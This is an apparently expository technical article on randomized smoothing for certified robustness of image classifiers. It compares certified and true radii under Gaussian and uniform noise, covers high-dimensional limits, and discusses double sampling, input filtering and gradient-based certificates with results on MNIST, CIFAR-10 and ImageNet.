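Gaussian noise gives the constant classifier an infinite certified radius if p is known exactly, because the noise reaches every part of the input space. The worst-case classifier therefore has no region, like the crescent outside the original ball, where it can change its output without changing p. The difference is not due to greater overlap, since with the same standard deviation per coordinate, the overlap after an attack of size ε is 2(1 − Φ(ε/2σ)), the same as the approximation for the ball.

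The advantage is large only when the vote share is high. The next table gives certified radii for large d, in standard deviations per coordinate. The uniform column uses the exact radius formula from Yang and colleagues, which becomes 2Φ⁻¹(1/4 + p/2) in the normal approximation.

| Vote share p | Uniform noise on a ball | Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
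| 0.9 | 1.05 | 1.28 |
| 0.99 | 1.32 | 2.33 |
| 1 | 1.35 | infinite |

In experiments on CIFAR-10, Yang and colleagues found that spherically symmetric noise distributions, including the uniform ball, performed about as well as Gaussian noise against ℓ2 attacks, but no better. They picked the best noise level separately for each attack size, so a larger r could offset the limit of uniform noise, with some loss of accuracy.

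In practice, sampling loss also limits the certified radius under Gaussian noise, to about 3.8σ with the usual 100,000 copies. Sun and colleagues prove that a constant classifier's certified radius can be made arbitrarily large with enough copies. Under uniform noise, 100,000 copies already bring the radius within 0.001 standard deviations of its limit, so more copies barely help. The constant classifier's shortfall therefore comes almost entirely from missing information under uniform noise and entirely from sampling loss under Gaussian noise.

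The 45° cone is similar. With Gaussian noise and d = 3,072, its true radius is about 55σ. Mohapatra and colleagues prove a rigorous but weaker bound: Gaussian smoothing with two classes moves the tip of a cone back by at least σ√(d−1)/(2√2 tan θ), about 20σ here. For an input at the original tip, the distance the tip moves is the true radius. An exact vote share would certify about 46σ, so missing information leaves less than a fifth of the true radius unproved. But p differs from 1 by less than 10⁻⁴⁰⁰, and no feasible number of noisy copies would include one that landed in the cone. A real certification run would therefore certify only 3.8σ, as it does for the constant classifier.

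## A ball-shaped decision region under Gaussian noise

In the previous section's example of a 45° cone under Gaussian noise, the vote share was so close to 1 that sampling loss hid everything else. A large gap between the certified and true radii can also occur at an ordinary vote share. Suppose h returns class 1 within a distance T of the input x and class 0 everywhere else. If T is set so that the vote share p is 0.84, the certified radius is σ, but for inputs the size of CIFAR-10 images the true radius is almost 9σ.

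*Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) uses this region in a proof discussed below. The calculation of the two radii is original and relies on normal approximations that are accurate when d is large.

### The two radii

A noisy copy x + η receives class 1 if the noise η is no longer than T. Dividing ‖η‖² by σ² gives a sum of d squared standard normal variables, which has a central chi-squared distribution with mean d and standard deviation √(2d). For CIFAR-10 that is 3,072 give or take 78, so nearly all noisy copies lie about 55σ from x. T has to be close to that distance, or p would be almost exactly 0 or 1. Write

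T² = σ²(d + z√(2d)),

where z counts standard deviations above the mean. Then p ≈ Φ(z), and the certified radius σΦ⁻¹(p) is about zσ.

An attack of size ε moves the centre of the noise away from the centre of the ball. The squared distance from x to a noisy copy, divided by σ², now has a noncentral chi-squared distribution. With λ = ε²/σ², its mean is d + λ and its standard deviation is √(2d + 4λ). The vote share after the attack is therefore about

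Φ((z√(2d) − λ) / √(2d + 4λ)).

This is the same for every direction of attack and falls as ε grows, so it is the optimal certificate. It reaches one half when λ = z√(2d), which gives a true radius of

σ√z (2d)^(1/4).

| Vote share p | Certified radius | True radius, MNIST | True radius, CIFAR-10 | True radius, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.25σ | 3.2σ | 4.5σ | 12σ |
| 0.84 (z = 1) | 1σ | 6.3σ | 8.9σ | 23σ |
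| 0.99 | 2.3σ | 9.6σ | 13.5σ | 36σ |

The approximation replaces both chi-squared distributions with normal ones, which ignores their slight skew. Correcting for the skew raises the true radii for z = 1 by less than 1%, and those in the bottom row by at most about 2%.

The squared distance explains the gap. If u is the component of the noise along the attack, an attack of size ε changes the squared distance from ‖η‖² to ‖η‖² + 2εu + ε². The middle term is as often negative as positive, so it pushes about as many noisy copies into the ball as out of it. Only the ε² term always helps the attacker. On CIFAR-10, an attack of size σ adds just σ² to a squared distance whose standard deviation is about 78σ². The worst-case classifier, by contrast, has its whole class 0 region on one side, so the attack gains votes there and loses none.

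The next table gives both certificates for CIFAR-10 with z = 1.

| Attack size ε | Single-noise certificate | Optimal certificate | ν |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1σ | 0.50 | 0.84 | 0.34 |
| 3σ | 0.02 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| 5σ | 0.00003 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 8.9σ | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 12σ | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |

Sampling error causes almost none of the shortfall. At a vote share of 0.84, estimating p from 100,000 noisy copies lowers the certified radius by about 0.015σ. Missing information causes the rest, almost 8σ.

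Smoothing itself reduces robustness far more. The base classifier is correct up to a distance of 56σ from x, but the smoothed classifier is correct only up to 8.9σ, and no certificate can recover that difference.

A trained network's decision region is unlikely to be a ball of this size. With pixel values from 0 to 1, two CIFAR-10 images are at most 55.4 apart. At σ = 1 the ball therefore contains every possible image, and all the class 0 votes come from noisy copies with pixel values outside the valid range. The assumption about the inside of the ball has some support, since Li and colleagues found that, for a significant portion of inputs, a well-trained ImageNet classifier may return the right class almost everywhere inside such a ball. This doesn't show how the classifier behaves outside the ball, where the example assumes class 0 everywhere.

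### What the dimension results limit

Several papers have proved limits on randomized smoothing in high dimensions, some of them for ℓk norms. An ℓk norm is the k-th root of the sum of the k-th powers of the absolute changes. As k grows, it approaches the ℓ∞ norm, the largest change to any single pixel. Changing all d pixels by the same amount a gives an ℓ2 length of a√d, so a certified ℓ2 radius of R gives an ℓ∞ radius of only R/√d. Li and colleagues observe that vote shares are almost the same across datasets of different sizes. The certified ℓ2 radius therefore stays about constant as d grows, while the ℓ∞ radius shrinks.

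*Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* and the paper by Yang and colleagues bound the radius for a range of norms. *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (Blum, Dick and colleagues, 2020) instead bounds how much noise a given radius requires. *Completing the Picture* (Wu, Bojchevski and colleagues, 2021) treats the ℓ2 norm.

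| Source | Attack norm | Smoothing noise | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* | ℓk, k > 2 | broad class with independent, identically distributed coordinates | radius at most of order d^(1/k − 1/2) |
| Yang and colleagues | ℓk, any k ≥ 1 | any, even if it varies with the input | radius at most of order min(1, d^(1/k − 1/2)) |
| Blum and colleagues | ℓk, k > 2 | any fixed distribution | variance at least of order ε²d^(1 − 2/k) on 99% of pixels |
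| Wu and colleagues | ℓ2 | continuous and symmetric about the origin | radius below about 5T/√d |

In the last row, T is the radius of the ball around x that contains a fraction p of the noise. For Gaussian noise, this is the same T as in the example above.

All four limits apply to guarantees that must hold for every base classifier with the measured vote shares. For example, Wu and colleagues prove their bound by choosing both a convenient classifier with the same vote share as h and an attack that defeats it.

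For the ball with z = 1, the bound 5T/√d is about 5.1σ on CIFAR-10 and 5.0σ on ImageNet, while the true radii are 8.9σ and 23σ. They can exceed the bound because it limits what anyone can prove from p, not how robust the smoothed classifier is.

Under Gaussian noise with a fixed σ, this ℓ2 bound does not shrink as the dimension grows. T grows like σ√d, which cancels the √d in the denominator and leaves about 5σ in any dimension. To show the bound shrinking, Wu and colleagues set σ = 1/√d, which keeps the length of the noise near 1, much like the fixed r of the previous section.

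Yang and colleagues prove their limit under two conditions. First, if a class has a vote share of at least 1/2 + s at x, it must keep at least half the votes everywhere within the radius, whatever the base classifier. Second, for any two inputs at least one unit apart, some base classifier must have vote shares that differ by at least a set amount. The second condition rules out using so much noise that every input looks the same. The proof treats smoothing as a map from inputs to probability distributions that must keep nearby inputs close together and distant ones apart. A geometric property of the norm, called its cotype, limits how well any map can do both. Yang and colleagues restrict the conclusion to certificates that use only the vote share, and suggest getting around the limit by collecting more information about the base classifier.

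Blum and colleagues start from a similar observation. If a guarantee holds for every base classifier, shifting the noise by any permitted attack can change the probability of any region by at most δ, the required gap between the top two vote shares. They show that for ℓ∞ attacks of size ε, this forces the noise to have an average variance per pixel of at least

ε²d(1 − δ) / (800δ²).

If an attack changes each pixel by up to 8 of 255 brightness levels and the vote shares are 0.75 and 0.25 (so δ is 0.5), the noise must have a typical size of at least 22 levels on CIFAR-10 and 155 on ImageNet. The ImageNet figure is 0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is heavy noise but within the range that Cohen and colleagues used on that dataset.

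To certify 8 levels on ImageNet from a vote share of 0.75, the ordinary Gaussian certificate needs a σ of about 4,600 levels, enough to hide any image. If h's decision region were a ball with the same vote share, a σ of 161 levels would be enough to give the smoothed classifier that robustness, although the vote share alone could not prove it.

### A limit that no certificate can remove

Ettedgui and colleagues argue that the limits in high dimensions are "not intrinsic" to smoothing and come from current certification methods. Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in *Higher-Order Certification for Randomized Smoothing*. They note that the derivatives of a Gaussian-smoothed classifier at x determine it everywhere, so a certificate that used all of them would be exact. They infer that the impossibility results cannot extend to such certificates, and that large radii would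 then be available in every norm.

The first inference is correct because those results concern what one can prove from vote shares. The second does not follow, because an exact certificate gives a large radius only if the true radius is large.

Theorem 6 of Li and colleagues gives a case where it is not large enough. They assume that h returns the right class throughout the ball that holds a fixed share, below 1, of the Gaussian noise, and that p equals this share, so h is wrong outside the ball. For any constant c > 0, once d is large enough, no method can certify an ℓ2 radius of c√d. In the proof, an attack of ℓ2 length at most c√d lowers the vote share to 0.49 or less, so the smoothed classifier is not robust at that distance. A radius proportional to √d matters because it would keep the ℓ∞ radius constant as d grows. It is also the fastest growth possible for images, since two images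 with pixel values between 0 and 1 are at most √d apart.

The ball calculation agrees with this theorem and also gives a rate. The true radius divided by √d is σ√z (2/d)^(1/4), which tends to zero as d grows. If the number of pixels grows by a factor of 16, the radius of the ball about quadruples, the true radius doubles and the certified radius stays the same.

The formula also implies that the true radius falls below c√d once d exceeds 2z²(σ/c)⁴. For z = 1 and c = 0.1σ, this threshold is 20,000 coordinates, more than a CIFAR-10 image has but fewer than an ImageNet photograph has. For c = 0.02σ, the rate that Li and colleagues guarantee with a different smoothing noise, the threshold is 12.5 million. For today's standard test images, the theorem therefore rules out only fairly large values of c.

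For ℓ∞ attacks, we can separate the causes of the unproved robustness quite precisely. The ball is the same in all directions, so its true ℓ∞ radius is its true ℓ2 radius divided by √d.

| Dataset, z = 1 | Certified ℓ∞ radius | True ℓ∞ radius |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.036σ | 0.22σ |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.018σ | 0.16σ |
| ImageNet | 0.0026σ | 0.060σ |

As the dimension d grows, the certified radius shrinks like 1/√d and the true radius like 1/d^(1/4). A better certificate could reduce the exponent from 1/2 to 1/4, but the remaining decline comes from the smoothed classifier itself. Ettedgui and colleagues are therefore right about only part of the decline in this example.

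Some classifiers with Gaussian smoothing avoid the problem in Theorem 6. The 45° cone in the previous section had a true radius of about σ√d, and even a small change to the ball can remove the limit. Suppose h returns class 0 only in a thin shell, where the squared distance from x is between σ²(d + √(2d)) and σ²(d + 2√(2d)), and class 1 everywhere else. Class 1 then gets about 0.864 of the vote at x. The shell is one standard deviation thick in squared distance, and an attack only increases the spread of the squared distances, so class 0 never gets more than about 38% of the vote. The true radius is therefore infinite, while the certified radius is 1.10σ. This is the one-number example from the first section, with squared distance replacing position.

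The limit in Theorem 6 therefore depends on h being wrong everywhere outside the ball. Li and colleagues' ImageNet evidence is about the inside of the ball, so it does not show that the limit applies to trained networks.

### Changing the smoothed classifier

If the smoothed classifier itself limits robustness, its predictions have to change. Changing only the shape of the noise may improve the ordinary certificate only slightly. Shu, Xiao and colleagues derived the certified radius for the family of exponential standard Gaussian distributions and found that it converges to the usual Gaussian formula as d grows.

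*Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Xia, Yu and colleagues, 2024) splits each image into two smaller ones. Neighbouring pixels are usually similar, so a half made of alternate pixels from across the image can keep most of the picture. A separate base classifier classifies each half under Gaussian noise, and the method returns the class with the highest sum of the two vote shares.

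Let p₁ and p₂ be the shares of the winning class in the two halves, and count all other votes as going to one rival. To change the prediction, the parts of the attack that fall on each half must have lengths that add up to at least σ(Φ⁻¹(p₁) + Φ⁻¹(p₂)). The halves share no pixels, so the squared length of the whole attack is the sum of the two squared lengths. The attacker does best by dividing the attack equally, which gives a certified radius of

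(σ/√2)(Φ⁻¹(p₁) + Φ⁻¹(p₂)).

If each half gets the same vote share as the full image, the certified radius grows by a factor of √2, but half an image is usually harder to classify. Two half-image shares of 0.95 give the same radius as a full-image share of 0.99, and two of 0.76 give the same radius as a full-image share of 0.84. If the half-image shares fall below those values, splitting gives a smaller certified radius. Xia and colleagues report substantial improvements in accuracy and certified robustness on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

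They describe the method as easing the curse of dimensionality because their upper bound on the radius falls like 1/√m + 1/√n, where m and n are the numbers of coordinates in the two halves. With equal halves, m = n = d/2 and this sum is 2√2/√d, so the bound still falls like 1/√d and only the constant improves.

The ball calculation gives a similar result for the true radius. If each half has its own ball-shaped region with z = 1, the smoothed classifier's true radius on CIFAR-10 rises from 8.9σ to about 10.5σ, or 19%, while the certified radius rises by 41%. Splitting therefore makes the smoothed classifier more robust and leaves a smaller proportion of its robustness unproved.

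Another idea is to let σ depend on the input, with more noise for images far from a decision boundary and less for those near one. *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing* (Súkeník, 2021) shows that earlier methods of this kind lacked formal guarantees. The ordinary proof compares two noise distributions with the same σ, but here an attack can also change σ by changing the input. The paper also finds that input-dependent smoothing generally suffers from the curse of dimensionality too, and that the noise variance can change only slowly, in percentage terms, from one input to the next.

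The typical length of the noise grows in proportion to σ. With the input fixed at x, z = 1 and an initial vote share of 0.84, half of the noisy copies fall outside the ball once σ has risen by 2.5% on MNIST, 1.3% on CIFAR-10 or 0.18% on ImageNet. A certificate that must hold for every base classifier must also hold for the one whose decision region is this ball, so σ can hardly vary within the region the certificate covers. If σ is exactly constant throughout the certified ball around x, the ordinary Gaussian certificate remains valid there, whatever σ is elsewhere. The limit of Yang and colleagues would still apply to guarantees based on vote shares alone, because it covers noise that varies with the input.

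## Adding one more noise distribution: double sampling

The ball-shaped classifier from the previous section and a half-space classifier can have the same vote share of 0.84 at x, but one more measurement can distinguish them. If we keep only the noisy copies that land inside the ball, the ball-shaped classifier returns class 1 for all of them, while the half-space classifier does so for only about 84%. This is because in high dimensions the length of the noise is almost independent of its component in any one direction. *Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing*, by Li and colleagues, builds a certificate on this idea.

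The method counts votes under both the smoothing noise and a second, probing noise. The vote share under the smoothing noise is p, written P_A in the paper's notation, and the share of class 1 under the probing noise is Q_A. The worst-case classifier now has to match both shares, while the smoothed classifier and its true radius stay the same.

### Two constraints instead of one

Let f(η) be the probability that a candidate classifier returns class 1 at x + η. For an attack δ, Li and colleagues minimise

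E₀[f(η + δ)]

subject to E₀[f(η)] = P_A, E₁[f(η)] = Q_A and 0 ≤ f(η) ≤ 1,

where E₀ averages over the smoothing noise and E₁ over the probing noise. Without the Q_A constraint, this is the earlier budget problem.

A small example shows what the second constraint does. The noisy inputs fall into four cells, depending on whether they are inside or outside a ball around x and whether they are at the front or the back. The front is the side the attack moves towards. The probing noise covers only the two cells inside the ball.

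| Cell | Smoothing noise at x | Smoothing noise after the attack | Probing noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside, back | 0.35 | 0.07 | 0.5 |
| Inside, front | 0.35 | 0.63 | 0.5 |
| Outside, back | 0.15 | 0.03 | 0 |
| Outside, front | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0 |

The attack multiplies the probability of each front cell by 1.8 and of each back cell by 0.2. As with Gaussian noise, the ratio depends only on the position along the attack direction.

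Let p = 0.7. If p is the only constraint, the worst-case classifier puts all of class 0's 30% at the front. The attack raises class 0's share to 54%, so class 1 loses with 46%. The outside front cell has room for only half of the original 30%, so at least the other half must lie inside the ball, where it makes up 21% of the probing noise. A half-space's boundary cuts the inside and outside cells in the same proportion, so it would give 30% of the probing noise to class 0.

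If the measured Q_A is 1, none of these classifiers qualifies. Class 0 has to fill the two outside cells, so the attack gains votes in one and loses them in the other, and class 1 keeps 70% of the votes. If Q_A is 0.9, class 0 can take a little of the inside front cell, and class 1 keeps 59%. The attack fails if Q_A is above 0.82. At 0.79 or below, the second measurement no longer helps.

The Neyman–Pearson lemma handles a single constraint, so Li and colleagues solve the dual problem, which has one multiplier for each vote share. The worst-case classifier returns class 1 where

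q₀(η − δ) < λ₁q₀(η) + λ₂q₁(η)

and class 0 elsewhere. Here q₀ and q₁ are the densities of the two noises, and λ₁ and λ₂ take the values that make both vote shares come out right. They prove that the dual has the same optimum as the original problem, so this step loses nothing. If λ₂ is zero, the rule reduces to the single threshold from before.

The multipliers again give the rates at which the certificate rises with p and Q_A. In the example with Q_A = 0.9, they are λ₁ = 0.2 for p and λ₂ = 1.12 for Q_A, so raising Q_A by 0.01 raises the certificate by 0.011, while raising p by 0.01 raises it by only 0.002.

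### From two vote counts to a radius

The algorithm uses bisection to search for the largest certifiable radius. Both noises are spherically symmetric, so it needs to test only one direction of attack. At each trial radius it finds the two multipliers, calculates the certificate by numerical integration over the length of the noise, and checks whether the result exceeds one half.

Finding the multipliers is easy when the probing noise is a truncated copy of the smoothing noise, meaning the same distribution restricted to lengths of at most T. Inside the ball of radius T, the two densities differ only by a constant factor, so the two vote shares determine how much of class 1 lies inside the ball and how much lies outside. Each part becomes an ordinary budget problem with its own threshold, which can be found with one bisection. The algorithm rounds so that numerical errors can only weaken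 the certificate. In the experiments, these computations took about 3 to 11 seconds per input, compared with around 200 seconds to classify the noisy copies of an ImageNet photograph.

Sampling gives an interval for each vote share, so the certificate has to hold for every pair of values in the two intervals. Taking the lower end of both is not always safe. The algorithm starts from the lower end for p and computes the share that the single-noise worst-case classifier would have under the probing noise.

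- If that share falls inside the interval for Q_A, the second measurement has excluded nothing, and the certificate is the single-noise one.
- If it lies above the interval, the algorithm uses the upper end for Q_A.
- If it lies below, the algorithm uses the lower end for Q_A and then looks for the worst p within its own interval.

Li and colleagues prove that this finds the worst pair.

The truncation length T can safely differ from input to input, because the probing noise doesn't affect the prediction. T is set from the lower bound on p, so that the ball usually holds half of the smoothing noise's probability mass, and more once p exceeds about 0.976. A slower search for the best T did about equally well. The similarly named *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) is a different method that uses one smoothed model to choose the noise level for another. Both noises therefore affect the prediction,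 and the certified radius is the smaller of the two models' radii.

### How much one extra number recovers

For the ball from the previous section, with z = 1 and inputs the size of CIFAR-10 images, the probing noise can be Gaussian noise truncated at the ball's radius. Then p = 0.84 and Q_A = 1. Because Q_A = 1, class 1 must fill the ball. The ball already accounts for class 1's whole vote share, so class 0 must fill the rest of the space. Only one classifier fits both values, and the certified radius rises from 1σ to the true radius of 8.9σ. Li and colleagues prove that, with two classes, the certified radius always reaches the true radius if the probing noise covers exactly one class's decision region.

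Finite sampling removes most of this gain. If the classifier assigns class 1 to all 50,000 probing copies, we can conclude with 99.95% confidence only that Q_A is at least 0.99985. The remaining 0.015% is enough for class 0 to occupy the part of the ball more than 3.6σ from x in the direction of the attack. An attack of about 3.3σ then ties the vote. With a million probing copies, the radius would be about 4.0σ. This is still several times the single-noise radius, but finite sampling limits it in the same way that it caps ordinary certificates at 3.8σ.

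### A radius that grows with the dimension

The main theoretical result of Li and colleagues depends on what they call the concentration property. Let T be the radius of the ball around x that holds a fraction P_con of ordinary Gaussian noise. The property holds if h returns the right class everywhere inside this ball, except on a set of zero volume, regardless of what h returns outside it.

To see whether a real network comes close, they took an ImageNet network trained for smoothing at σ = 0.5 and picked 100 test photographs, of which it classified 89 correctly without noise. For each of these, they drew 1,000 random perturbations at each of several lengths. For most photographs, accuracy was almost 1 up to some threshold length and almost 0 beyond it. So in random directions, the ball-shaped region of the previous section describes this network fairly well, both inside and outside the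 ball. However, the theorem requires accuracy inside the ball to be exactly 1, which a thousand samples cannot show.

Under ordinary Gaussian smoothing, the concentration property cannot guarantee a radius that grows like √d, by Theorem 6 of the same paper. Theorem 2 therefore changes the smoothing noise too. It uses a generalized Gaussian distribution with density proportional to

‖η‖^(−2k) exp(−‖η‖²/(2σ′²)), where σ′² = σ²d/(d − 2k).

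The choice of σ′ keeps the average squared length at σ²d. Setting k = 0 gives the ordinary Gaussian distribution. The theorem requires k to be less than d/2 but within 15 of it, and the probing noise is the same distribution truncated at T. If the concentration property holds and d is large enough, the certified radius is at least 0.02σ√d.

This is 1.1σ for CIFAR-10 images (d = 3,072) and 7.8σ for ImageNet images (d = 150,528). The proof as written requires d to be at least 25,000 and at least 20,000/P_con, which excludes CIFAR-10. These thresholds come from loose inequalities, and direct calculation shows that the steps of the proof also hold at d = 3,072 if P_con is at least about 0.35.

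The theorem works because a large k spreads out the lengths of the noise. With d = 3,072, the middle 80% of lengths range from 54.5σ to 56.3σ for ordinary Gaussian noise, and from 40σ to 69σ for noise with k = d/2 − 6.

An attack of length r adds about r² to the squared distance between x and a typical noisy copy. On ImageNet, an attack of 0.1σ√d, or 39σ, adds about 1,500σ². Under ordinary Gaussian noise, the squared lengths have a standard deviation of about 550σ², so this attack moves most of the noise across the edge of the ball. With k = d/2 − 4, the standard deviation is about 75,000σ², so the same attack barely changes the fraction of noise inside the ball. This larger standard deviation grows in proportion to d. If r grows like √d, r² does too, so the ratio between them stays the same in any high dimension.

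The rest of the proof is short. The truncated probing noise stays inside the ball, so Q_A = 1 and class 1 must fill the ball. At worst, class 0 has everything outside. The vote is then safe as long as at least half of the shifted noise lands in the ball, which in high dimensions requires approximately

r² ≤ T² − m,

where m is the median squared length of the smoothing noise. T² is close to σ²d, the mean squared length. The generalized distribution is skewed, with its median clearly below its mean, and this leaves room for an attack.

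The constant 0.02 is far from optimal. With P_con = 0.5, the approximate condition gives a radius of about 13σ on CIFAR-10 for k = d/2 − 6 and about 111σ on ImageNet for k = d/2 − 4. In the ImageNet case p could be as low as 0.57, and a single-noise certificate would then prove a radius of less than 0.2σ. All these figures assume that we know Q_A = 1 without sampling. In simulations by Li and colleagues, estimating Q_A from finitely many copies quickly suppressed the √d growth, although double sampling still gave larger radii than the single-noise certificate.

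### What the experiments gained

The experiments used 1,000 test inputs from each dataset and 100,000 noisy copies of each input. The single-noise certificate used all the copies to estimate p. Double sampling used 50,000 to estimate each vote share, with a 99.95% confidence interval for each, so both methods had 99.9% confidence overall. All experiments used generalized Gaussian smoothing noise, with k equal to d/2 − 12 for MNIST, d/2 − 6 for CIFAR-10 and d/2 − 4 for ImageNet.

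On ImageNet the probing noise was truncated. On the other two datasets the concentration property held less well, and a probing noise with the same k but a σ one fifth smaller worked better.

The next table gives certified accuracy, the percentage of inputs that are correctly classified and certified at the stated radius. The base classifiers were trained on noisy images, and each figure is the best result across three noise levels.

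| Dataset | Certificate | Radius 1.0 | Radius 2.0 | Radius 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | single-noise | 88.4% | 25.5% | 0.9% |
| MNIST | double sampling | 89.8% | 34.1% | 1.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | single-noise | 18.9% | 4.1% | 0.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | double sampling | 20.6% | 6.4% | 0.1% |
| ImageNet | single-noise | 33.2% | 13.7% | 3.6% |
| ImageNet | double sampling | 35.3% | 18.7% | 5.7% |

The second measurement helped most at medium and large radii. At σ = 1 it raised the average certified radius by about 5% on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and by 11% on ImageNet. The gains were similar in size for models trained with Consistency and SmoothMix, two training methods designed for smoothed classifiers.

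Each pair of rows describes the same smoothed classifiers, so these are real reductions in missing information, but they are tiny compared with the radii in Theorem 2. Sampling error and training are two reasons. When Li and colleagues applied generalized Gaussian smoothing to a network trained on ordinary Gaussian noise, double sampling roughly doubled the certified radius. Training on the generalized noise raised certified accuracy but weakened the concentration property and favoured the single-noise certificate. They note that existing training methods were all designed for that certificate, and suggest looking for methods that preserve concentration.

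The choice of smoothing noise is a bigger problem. Li and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary Gaussian smoothing, with strong training and the single-noise certificate, matched or slightly outperformed their method.

### A reproduction and a family of variants

Gupta, Gupta and colleagues (2023) repeated the MNIST and CIFAR-10 experiments three times in *[Re] Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing*. Using models trained on noisy images, they certified 32.7 ± 2.2% of MNIST inputs and 6.2 ± 0.3% of CIFAR-10 inputs at radius 2.0, in line with the original 34.1% and 6.4%. They also ran both certificates with ordinary Gaussian smoothing, which separates the effect of the certificate from that of the noise. The next table shows their average certified radii on CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5.

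| Training | Generalized noise, single-noise certificate | Generalized noise, double sampling | Ordinary Gaussian, single-noise certificate | Ordinary Gaussian, double sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy images | 0.435 | 0.467 | 0.503 | 0.496 |
| Consistency | 0.608 | 0.610 | 0.681 | 0.658 |
| SmoothMix | 0.638 | 0.638 | 0.713 | 0.691 |

In every row, switching to generalized noise reduces the radius by more than double sampling increases it. With ordinary Gaussian noise, double sampling is slightly worse than the single-noise certificate.

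The lengths of the noise probably explain this last result. The probing noise in these runs was Gaussian with a σ of 0.4. In 3,072 dimensions, nearly all of it lies in a shell about 22 from x, while the smoothing noise lies in a shell about 28 from x. Each shell is less than 1 thick, so the two noises hardly overlap. The probing votes come from a region that the smoothing noise does not reach, before or after a small attack, so they exclude almost none of the dangerous classifiers but still use half of the sampling budget. Generalized Gaussian noise has a wide enough range of lengths for the two distributions to overlap.

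Shu, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of Exponential Gaussian Distribution on (Double Sampling) Randomized Smoothing*, varied the generalized noise by replacing the exponent 2 inside the exponential with other values. If the concentration property holds, smaller exponents usually give a larger constant than exponent 2 does, so in theory they should work better. With real networks, larger exponents did better. At radius 2.0 on ImageNet, double sampling certified 13.1% of inputs with an exponent of 1, 18.8% with the original 2 and 20.7% with 8. The largest gain over the original was 6.4 percentage points, at radius 3.25.

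A larger exponent narrows the range of noise lengths. In the ImageNet setting, the standard deviation of the length falls from about 25% of its mean at an exponent of 2 to about 15% at 8. Real networks therefore seem to do better with noise closer to the ordinary Gaussian, whose lengths hardly vary. Ordinary Gaussian smoothing did better still, with 21.5% at radius 2.0, although the networks had been trained on the generalized noise. Shu and colleagues suspect that the ordinary Gaussian's result is an upper limit for the whole family. They also found that double sampling's advantage over the single-noise certificate shrinks as the exponent grows.

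Double sampling thus seems to help most with noises that give a less robust smoothed classifier. Not all newer work has adopted it. For example, the certificate Zargarbashi and colleagues used in 2026 still depends on h only through p.

### Discarding noisy copies is not the same thing

A program can produce truncated noise by drawing ordinary smoothing noise and discarding every copy whose noise is longer than T. Q_A is then the vote share among the remaining copies. Double sampling uses Q_A only to exclude candidates, because substituting it for p in the formula σΦ⁻¹(p) can overstate the radius. For the ball above, Q_A = 1 would give an infinite radius, while the smoothed classifier's true radius is 8.9σ.

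The substitution can fail even if the system also discards copies when it predicts. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) gives an example with one input coordinate and σ = 1. A filter keeps a noisy copy only if the base classifier is more than 90% confident. This happens below −1, where the base classifier returns class 0, and above 1, where it returns class 1. The filtered classifier returns the majority class among the copies that are kept.

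At an input of −0.1, a noisy copy lands below −1 with probability 0.184 and above 1 with probability 0.136. Class 0 therefore has 57.6% of the surviving votes, and the ordinary formula gives a radius of 0.191. But by symmetry the prediction changes at 0, so moving the input to 0.01, a shift of only 0.11, changes the label.

The ordinary proof limits how fast the probability of a fixed region can change as the noise moves. The share among survivors is a ratio of two such probabilities, and the fraction of copies that survive also changes with the input. Khilji and colleagues correct the calculation by counting discarded copies in the total. Applying the two-class formula to 0.184 and 0.136 gives

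½(Φ⁻¹(0.184) − Φ⁻¹(0.136)) = ½(−0.9 + 1.1) = 0.1,

which is the exact distance to the change of label. The correction needs no further model evaluations and leaves the filtered classifier as it was.

They also prove that, without information about the filter, a vote share among the samples that pass it guarantees no positive radius. For any share between one half and 1, there is a filter for which the label changes arbitrarily close to the input.

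The ordinary formula is valid for a filtered classifier if the filter keeps a fixed convex region, one that contains the straight line between any two of its points. A ball is convex, so a system that kept only copies inside a fixed ball could use the formula. The resulting radius would apply to that filtered classifier, not to the one that counts every vote. The confidence filter in the example keeps a region made of two separate pieces, which is not convex. Khilji and colleagues found the same failure in a released confidence filter and verified label changes inside the radii that the substitution gave.

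## Adding the gradient at the same input

A certificate can also use more information from the original noisy copies, without a second noise distribution. The single-noise certificate doesn't take into account which side of x each class 0 vote fell on. The gradient of the vote share at x, which lists its rate of change along each input coordinate, provides part of this information. It is large if the class 0 votes lie mostly on one side of x and small if the two sides balance.

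### Finding the gradient from hard labels

A base classifier that returns only a class has no useful gradient of its own, since its output is constant almost everywhere and jumps at the boundaries. The smoothed vote share changes gradually. Under Gaussian noise η, its gradient at x is

∇p = E[η · 1(h(x + η) = 1)] / σ²,

where 1(·) equals 1 if h returns class 1 and 0 otherwise. One averages the noise vectors, counting those of class 0 copies as zero, and divides by σ². This works because moving the centre of the noise by a small δ multiplies the density at x + η by about 1 + η·δ/σ².

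In the one-number example with x = 0 and σ = 1, class 0 occupies the stripe between 1 and 2. Its votes are 13.6% of the total and lie on average 1.38 above x. The noise as a whole averages zero, so the class 1 copies contribute −0.136 × 1.38 = −0.188, which is the gradient.

For a given p, a half-space has the largest possible gradient. The vote share rises fastest in a given direction when class 1 covers the share p of the noise that lies farthest in that direction, and that region is a half-space. Its gradient has length φ(Φ⁻¹(p))/σ, where φ is the standard normal density. At p = 0.8 and σ = 1, this is 0.28. A measured gradient of 0.14 therefore rules out the half-space, the worst case on which the single-noise certificate is based.

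### The first-order certificate

Mohapatra and colleagues add a gradient constraint to the search for the worst-case classifier. They minimise the vote share of g at x + δ over all classifiers g whose vote share and gradient at x match those of h.

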